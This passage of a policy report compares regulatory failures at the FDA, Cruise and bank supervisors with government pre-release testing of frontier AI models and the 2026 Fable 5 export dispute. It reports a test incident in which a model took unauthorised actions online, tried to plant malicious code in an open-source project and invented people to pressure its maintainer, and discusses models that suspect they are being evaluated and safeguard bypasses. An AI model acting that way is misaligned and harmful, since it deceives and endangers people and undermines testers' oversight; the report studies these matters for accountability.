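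The company got more than it had wanted, partly because it kept quiet. An official who is enthusiastic about a treatment, as Dunn was, can mislead himself with little help from the company. The investigators also found that Dunn had committed the agency to joint work before anyone had analyzed whether it was justified.

The FDA's defence is stronger than this account might suggest. In Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022), the agency replied that it is "the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" because officials need the information to make decisions. Its internal review had concluded that the contacts before Biogen applied for approval were appropriate given the lack of Alzheimer's treatments, although they "exceeded the norm in some respects". Biogen also defended its conduct.

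Later results also gave some support to the FDA's view of plaque. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another drug that removes plaque, had benefited patients in a confirmatory trial, and the FDA gave it traditional approval in 2023. The lecanemab results do not show whether Aduhelm works. Biogen stopped selling Aduhelm in 2024 and ended the trial that would have answered that question.

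The internal review was much more critical of the joint document, which it called inappropriate when FDA offices disagreed so much. The review was finished on 30 May 2021, so the agency had this criticism when it approved the drug eight days later.

The review began because of letters from Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group that had worked out how closely Biogen and the FDA collaborated from public press releases and presentation documents. A later letter from Public Citizen (2021) quoted press reports of almost daily contact in the summer of 2019. If Biogen and the FDA had been more discreet about their partnership, there might have been no inquiry.

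The FDA took several years to make changes. In August 2022 it was still carrying out its own reviewers' recommendations. The timetable remained unclear after the congressional report, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Post-Aduhelm Reforms Include Updated Alzheimer's Development Guidance*. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) reported that the agency was also examining its use of joint briefing documents. In March 2024 the FDA issued revised draft guidance on early Alzheimer's drugs (FDA, 2024).

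By October 2024 the FDA had updated its internal procedures for recording contacts with companies. On 18 May 2026 the HHS OIG closed its recommendation on meeting records as implemented. The same day, it closed as unimplemented a proposal to require a council of senior FDA officials to advise on certain disputed applications. The FDA had objected that this would waste scarce staff time. The reforms therefore make it easier to reconstruct a review like Aduhelm's afterwards, but do less to bring in a second opinion during one.

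### Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

When Cruise talked to NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the San Francisco mayor's office the next day, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. The company planned to show officials the dragging by playing the full video, but its poor internet connection may have kept them from seeing the end clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging.

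Cruise also omitted from both of its written reports to NHTSA that the car had dragged the woman. The agency's standing order then required a report within one day of such a crash and an update on day 10. The dragging was the most important fact for a safety agency because it was a failure of Cruise's own software, while the first impact was largely another driver's fault.

The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

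Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. In its January 2024 report, it blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise's leaders or staff had meant to mislead officials.

Federal prosecutors took a harsher view than the law firm Cruise had hired. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, paid a $500,000 fine and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Cruise paid for the law firm's account and had an interest in its conclusion, though the firm criticized the company on other points. Cruise made its admission to avoid a trial,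 so no court tested the evidence of intent. The admission deserves somewhat more weight, because a company has little reason to confess to a crime that prosecutors couldn't prove.

NHTSA had already settled its own case with Cruise through a consent order in September 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million, produce a plan for better reporting and meet the agency regularly for at least two years. It also had to report its fleet size and mileage, which other companies don't have to report under the standing order.

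The federal penalties came to $2 million, a small amount for a company in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the California permits hurt Cruise far more. In the disclosure inequality, most of L, the loss from hiding bad news, came from a state agency that could stop the cars from driving. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

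The standing order still mattered legally because it gave Cruise a clear duty to report. Lying to federal officials is a crime in the US even in a voluntary conversation, but leaving something out may not be. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned convictions for concealment because the defendant, who had voluntarily asked for ethics advice, had no legal duty to disclose everything relevant. A company that briefs an agency under a voluntary agreement could be in a similar position, unless the agreement or a law requires it to report particular facts.

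### Why the remedies differ

These four cases involved different problems, and a reform that would have helped in one could have been useless in another.

| | Did officials know the key facts? | Would fuller records have helped? | Did officials have strong enough powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed: deference | Partly | Yes, if they included early drafts that superiors softened | Yes |
| SVB: slow escalation | Mostly, but late on interest rates | Not much | Yes |
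| Aduhelm: missing records | Yes | Yes, for outsiders judging the decision | Yes |
| Cruise: incomplete disclosure | Not at first | No, because Cruise's report was itself incomplete | Mostly, though only after the crash |

A lack of powers was not the main problem in any of these cases. Bank supervisors could have penalised SVB, and the FDA could have rejected Aduhelm. The cases fit poorly with the enforcement pyramid, which assumes that an official whose advice fails will move up to a stronger measure. SVB's supervisors had stronger measures available but hesitated to use them.

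The remedies can also conflict. Requiring staff to document every call would have helped the Aduhelm investigators, but SVB's supervisors were already spending time gathering evidence when they should have acted. A deadline might have worked better for SVB, such as a rule that an MRA open for a year goes to a more senior official unless someone justifies the delay in writing. Incomplete disclosure needs a different remedy, such as access to raw data that the company hasn't summarised. If NHTSA had automatically received the full video and vehicle logs, what Cruise's staff chose to mention would have mattered much less.

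### Consultations that nobody investigates

US law requires an inspector general to review a bank failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, but nobody has to review a bank that quietly fixed its problems. Because inquiries follow failures, it is easy to mistake a common feature of oversight for a cause of failure.

An inquiry that examines only failures can make consensus-building look harmful even when it made no difference. Suppose supervisors find serious problems at 1,000 banks and seek consensus before acting at 900 of them. If nine of those 900 banks later fail, along with one of the other 100, the failure rate is 1% in both groups. An inquiry into the ten failures would still find slow consensus-building in 90% of them.

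Inquiries tend to pass over the findings that supervisors closed, as SVB's file shows. If supervisors issued 54 findings from 2019 and 31 were open at the end of 2022, they must have closed at least 23. Some of those may have prevented losses, perhaps without a formal penalty, but nobody can say which, because a loss that didn't happen leaves nothing to investigate. The comparison with similar banks is more useful than the count of 31 alone because it shows that SVB was unusual, but it doesn't show how many other banks with many open findings survived.

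Hindsight adds to the problem, because anyone who reads SVB's file after the failure knows to look for interest rate risk. Examiners in 2021 had to pick that risk out from many others, including technology and credit weaknesses that might have become serious instead.

The HHS inspector general did better than most by looking beyond the Aduhelm scandal. The office reviewed 24 accelerated approvals, ten chosen because people it interviewed had raised concerns about them and 14 drawn at random from the other 268. Three of the ten, including Aduhelm, worried the inspector general, but none of the 14 chosen at random raised similar concerns.

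That is reassuring, but 14 is a small sample. If a fifth of the 268 approvals had been as troubling, a random draw of 14 would miss all of them about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). A rate of 20% is therefore unlikely, but at a rate of 5% the draw would miss all of them about half the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49).

Records were also incomplete for drugs other than Aduhelm. The inspector general identified 152 meetings across the 24 drugs. The files mention about 36 of them (24%) only in passing, with no minutes or summary. Some of these meetings may have been trivial, but the files don't contain enough information to tell.

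The same method would work for bank supervision and AI testing. An inspector general could take a random sample of closed MRAs, or of AI model tests that ended without public dispute, and find out what officials asked for and what the firms changed. The names could stay confidential. Such a review would cost far less than an inquiry into a failure, and it could find successes as well as mistakes that happened to cause no harm.

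## Government access to unreleased AI models: the record of tests and refusals

Governments have tested unreleased AI models since 2024, but only with the developers' consent. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, companies and governments agreed on a plan for testing new models. At the next, in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how governments took part, "if at all". A company could keep these promises without showing any government an unreleased model. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, quotes the promises on outside evaluations and government involvement.

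Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that the company had published no safety report for the model, in apparent violation of promises it had made to the US government and at the summit. Google published its first report 22 days after the release, and the eight-page document had only a brief section on safety tests, according to TIME. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

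Google replied that it was honouring the Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. But it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it. The lawmakers had a good case that Google was late in explaining its testing, but a weaker one on access, because companies did not promise in the Seoul commitments to give governments models before public release.

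### What the testers found

Other developers did give early access. The US and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the findings in each area and accompanies a longer technical report. The best documented cases of a developer fixing something because of government tests came in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe each company's work with the two institutes.

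| What they tested | Tester | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user | CAISI | Early access, then attacks on the released product | Two weaknesses, both fixed within one business day |
| Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AISI | From May 2025, before and after release | More than a dozen detailed reports and several kinds of repair |
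| Filters that block misuse of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both | Before and after release | Repairs, and a redesign after one finding |

Under certain conditions, the two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought nobody could exploit the weaknesses, then built an attack that worked about half the time. They had used their early access to learn how the system was built, but the testing that led to the quickest repair on record took place after OpenAI had released the product.

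UK AISI staff attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week from May until August, by which time OpenAI had released both products. The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a general way around them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

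Both companies gave the testers far more access than customers get, including unreleased safeguards, versions of models with protections removed, and details of how the defences worked. Anthropic also let testers see its filters' scores in real time and kept in daily contact with them at critical times. This access makes the results harder to interpret, because testers who know how a defence works will find weaknesses that most attackers would miss. A long list of findings therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a product was easy to abuse.

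The companies wrote most of this record. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the in-depth access and refers readers to the companies' posts for the lessons. The FDA, by contrast, can correct the minutes that device makers draft. OpenAI gave a repair time for CAISI's two findings but not for UK AISI's dozen or more. Some of UK AISI's findings led to product changes, some to better enforcement and some to retrained filters, but OpenAI didn't say how many it left unaddressed.

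Neither company described delaying a release because of what testers found. Most of the repairs were probably easier than a delay, and Parrillo's interviews suggest that firms readily accept advice that is easy to follow. Anthropic's redesign is the best evidence that testers can prompt larger changes, because the company could have patched only the single weakness.

### More than 40 evaluations, and a later start

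CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since it signed its first agreements. NIST gave no breakdown by model, stage or outcome. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that the center's credibility will depend on whether its assessments change what companies release, which can't be judged from a total. Forty tests would be a good record if each led to a repair. If officials just filed the results away, the tests might still have taught the government something about AI, but they would not have made the models safer.

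Governments may now get access too late for developers to fix some of the problems that testing finds. Under the voluntary framework that the White House settled with developers in August, officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The results are more relevant because officials test something close to what customers will get, but the developer has less time to act on them. A company could fit a one-day repair into a 30-day review, but a redesign like Anthropic's might well take longer, and UK AISI's three months of work with OpenAI would not have fitted.

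During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its use by the developer's own staff. This would help address a risk that rules that apply only at release don't cover, because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. It would also make participation more burdensome for developers.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that most worry US officials. A voluntary American review would have had trouble covering Chinese models anyway, but the framework may also leave out American developers who would like to take part.

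### Washington's request about British testing

British testers depend on American companies for most of the models they want to examine, and in September 2026 the US government intervened. Anthropic had already released one model, Mythos 5.1, to selected US organisations without giving it to UK AISI first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them.

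The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If so, the policy was fairly new, since the US and UK governments had tested o1 together less than two years earlier.

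The security argument has some merit, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if someone stole it, and each organisation that holds a copy is another possible source of a leak. UK AISI had also just had an accident. In late July, models it was testing acted against real people on the internet, and it paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). UK AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on the September models in any case. However, none of the officials quoted gave the accident as a reason for the request, and UK AISI also tests for other dangers.

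eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testing after launch is better than nothing, but comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before customers use the model. If the US review took 30 days and the developer launched the next day, UK AISI would have no time to test the model before release, even though nobody had refused it access outright.

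On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. This supports the Telegraph's account, since it shows that at least one developer had resumed early access within about a month.

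The gap was short, but it exposed a weakness in voluntary access. UK AISI needed the developer's consent and, in practice, also needed the US government not to object, although that government had no part in its arrangements with the companies. UK AISI had no legal right to a model, so it had no decision to appeal. Unnamed officials made the request public, and a newspaper later reported its reversal. The European Commission's legal powers put it in a stronger position, though a company under conflicting pressure from the Commission and the US government could still delay.

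A request from the White House carries more weight than one from a testing institute. Earlier in the year, during the dispute over Fable 5, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so the company had good reason to take even a polite request seriously. Under Álvarez Ugarte's broad definition, such a request from officials with power over a firm counts as a threat. Noah's narrower definition would require evidence that officials had linked the request to a sanction or a benefit, and no such evidence is public. Anthropic may simply have agreed with the reasoning, or valued its American agreement more than its British one.

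### Money and leadership

The US government was asking UK AISI, the better-funded tester, to wait. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That implies a budget of roughly $80 million for UK AISI. At two evaluations a month, CAISSI would have about $417,000 for each, even if it spent nothing on standards or research.

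The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Staff from other US agencies join CAISSI's evaluations, and the NSA has its own experts and budget. UK AISI pays for research and grants as well as tests. But CAISSI is the companies' main point of contact with the government. The loss of the thrift supervisors in Little Rock suggests what can happen when an oversight body keeps its responsibilities but loses the staff to carry them out.

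CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job, which he held for four days. According to SecureWorld, White House officials had raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has since served as acting director.

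This turnover matters more for a body that works by agreement than it would for a bank regulator, where a new supervisor inherits legal powers and a file of open findings. A new head of CAISI inherits relationships with a handful of companies, and the center has no permanent legal standing to rely on if those relationships weaken.

OpenAI, which CAISSI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI argued that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems and that Congress should build on state laws to create a single national regime. This support is poor evidence for or against regulatory capture. A company that wanted weak oversight could have let a $10 million agency decline, but it might also prefer one federal tester it knows well to several demanding states.

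### Reporting to the White House

In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked developers to keep their models from the British. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

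On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. Critics worried that the White House might politicise the center's decisions, and that the center's findings might be altered or muted out of deference to the technology industry. The story gives no example of an altered finding, and the center had stopped publishing reports by then, so an outsider would have been unlikely to notice one.

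There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. CAISI can't block a release, so if its staff found something alarming in a model a week before launch, they would need to reach someone the company would listen to. The September request suggests that companies listen to the White House. Supporters also hope that a higher profile will bring more money.

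So far the benefits are hard to see. By October, Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved for about half a year, but in November the center still had a $10 million budget and no permanent director. Federal budgets change slowly, so this is only weak evidence against the supporters' case.

The White House's authority over developers is also unclear. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority. The task force nevertheless said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. By contrast, when NHTSA ordered carmakers to report crashes, it could cite an act of Congress and a daily fine for noncompliance.

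### Capture and political direction

One worry is **industry capture**, where testers are lenient with developers because of the developers' influence. It is easy to confuse with **political direction**, where testers do what elected leaders or their appointees want, which might help or hurt a developer.

Suppose CAISI's staff find that a model could help an amateur attack a water utility, but the version that reaches the cabinet calls the risk "limited". The developer may have persuaded the staff that its safeguards were adequate, or an official may have softened the finding because the president had just praised American AI. If the company was out of favour, the same official might have made the finding sound worse. Someone who saw only the final version couldn't tell which of these had happened, but an inspector general could probably find out from the drafts and emails.

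Burns's removal fits political direction better than regulatory capture. His past employers raise a typical revolving-door concern, which giving up his shares only partly resolved. But the White House objected to his ties with the one company it was fighting, and a general concern about industry influence would have applied to his time at OpenAI as well. The September request also looks like political direction. Both developers had publicly praised their work with UK AISI a year earlier, and there is no sign that they wanted it to stop.

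Industry influence may be stronger over the framework itself. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval. The critics in the Associated Press story suggest that the two problems can also combine, if companies lobby the White House and the White House then pressures the testers. Moving CAISSI's leaders closer to the president would make that easier.

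A waiting period before testers can join a developer would reduce one risk of capture but not pressure from senior officials. A law giving the director a fixed term would protect against sudden dismissal. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI oversight under a civilian-led framework. Some political direction is legitimate, because the president is elected and CAISI's staff are not. The president can reasonably decide which risks the center should study first, but changing its test findings is much harder to justify.

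### When a test causes harm

Government testing can itself create dangers. In July 2026 UK AISI was comparing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each model had to break in and retrieve a piece of data. To measure the most an attacker could do with the models, it had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

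| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

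The table can't support a precise estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. UK AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so the model believed it could not succeed within the rules. These errors can't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where the model had what it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) later examined the model's part in the incident separately.

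UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Its staff had no system for watching the tests as they ran. They had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The institute has since restricted internet access and added live monitoring.

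UK AISI handled the aftermath well. It told the public within a week, far sooner than the FDA or the Federal Reserve did in the cases that inquiries later examined. The test also revealed behaviour that UK AISI had never seen, and it is better to discover such behaviour in a model with few users. Private testing has produced similar accidents. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after an outside testing firm misconfigured an evaluation. Still, a developer that hands over a model with its safeguards off now has to consider what the tester might let the model do, which could become a reason, or an excuse, to refuse access.

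### Models that suspect a test

Even a well-run test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In AISI's tests, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

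A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of tasks when it believes the task is real, and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the testers will observe a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%.

If it suspects a test in only 5% of its real work, customers will experience a rate of

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%,

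which is seven times as high.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test. A model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. Testers could look separately at the runs in which it suspected nothing, but 500 runs would include only about 20 of those. In the example, they would expect two violations among the 20, too few to estimate a rate with any confidence.

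The problem affects some tests more than others. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's filters in 2025, it was mostly testing whether software around the model would catch a dangerous request, so the model's suspicions should have made little difference. Those suspicions matter most when testers want to know what a model will do when nobody is watching. Testers could make their scenarios more realistic, but the July accident shows the danger of making them too real. They could also compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work, inside the company or with customers, but they would have to ask the developer for those records.

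## The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5

US and British officials tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the company released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted access to the model so severely that Anthropic switched it off worldwide. The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, after more than two weeks of private talks. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from unnamed people on one side or the other, and their accounts conflict on several important points.

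### Testing and distrust before the launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters that pass risky cybersecurity requests to an older model. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for fixing flaws in important software before attackers find them.

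Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the two sides also quarrelled over Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

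It is unclear whether the government approved Fable's release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a general way around them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a source close to the company, that Anthropic told officials about the launch several times and they did not object.

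Both sources may be describing the same conversations. The June executive order gave officials no power to approve or block a model, so Anthropic could have taken their silence as consent while the officials felt free to object later. The FDA reduces this kind of confusion in its Pre-Submission meetings by giving advice in writing and warning companies not to treat silence as approval.

### 11 and 12 June

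Amazon researchers testing Fable found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. Herrera and Nolan got this account from two people familiar with Amazon. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

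The two sides disagree about what officials asked Anthropic to do on Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

They also disagree about how Anthropic responded. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that it refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix problems. An official claimed that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario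 Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The company's source denied that there was a retreat and put executives in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Anthropic may have been willing to fix the weakness while keeping Fable available, but it evidently did not withdraw the model when officials first asked. According to Anthropic's own source, the 90-minute deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., and customers kept their access until about 10 p.m. Whether the delay was reasonable depends largely on what officials had told the company about the danger.

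Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

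### How an is-informed letter works

Lutnick had used an **is-informed letter**, which the Commerce Department sends to impose an export licence requirement on one named company. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence because of a risk that foreign military intelligence will get the item. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives the letter. The company can apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications "with a presumption of denial", so the requirement is close to a ban.

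BIS can do this in a day partly because Congress exempted export controls from most of the law that governs other agencies' procedures. According to the text on GovInfo, the exemption covers the usual notice-and-comment process and the usual route to judicial review.

BIS also doesn't need other departments to agree before sending such a letter. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review of the Anthropic letter had taken place and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. One department could therefore restrict the models in an afternoon. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so they would have had a say if Anthropic had applied for a licence.

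Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had not previously used one to control who could use an AI model.

### How serious the weakness was

Sacks said the bypass gave users an operable cyber weapon. Fox Business reported that it let users access the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

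Anthropic's account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is much milder. It acknowledges that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

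This is good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated added little to what attackers could already do. It is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have got from Fable with the same method, because the underlying model was far more capable than the models in the comparison. Anthropic was also slow to give a full account. Its 12 June statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code.

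The government has not published its own evaluation. Kessler testified that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, does such evaluations. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials might have thought that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model. But if Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion correctly, somebody should explain why the department acted so drastically.

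The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed on how to grade such weaknesses. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how far a bypass takes attackers beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

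### From partial access to withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. Herrera and Nolan reported an impasse by Tuesday. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took part in later talks and met Lutnick in person. Amodei kept his distance, which reduced friction, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

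On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable remained restricted. He kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

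Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. It had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos to more of its Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a licence.

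Anthropic made several commitments in return. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter lists commitments to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic said it would give officials early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and would assign staff to help with the testing. It would also notify officials quickly about significant bypasses and let them test the repairs. Finally, it promised to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research and to work towards a voluntary standard for all developers.

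Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the controls, objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

This could discourage the reporting that Anthropic promised. Suppose a suspension would cost the company $200 million, and officials would impose one whether the company reported a weakness or they discovered it. In the disclosure inequality, C and L would then both be 200. Since p, the chance of discovery, can't exceed 1, p × L can't exceed C, and a company that cared only about money wouldn't report the weakness. Officials can avoid this by treating reported weaknesses more leniently than hidden ones, but Lutnick's letter apparently doesn't promise that.

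### The legal objections

A customer who uses Fable over the internet sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

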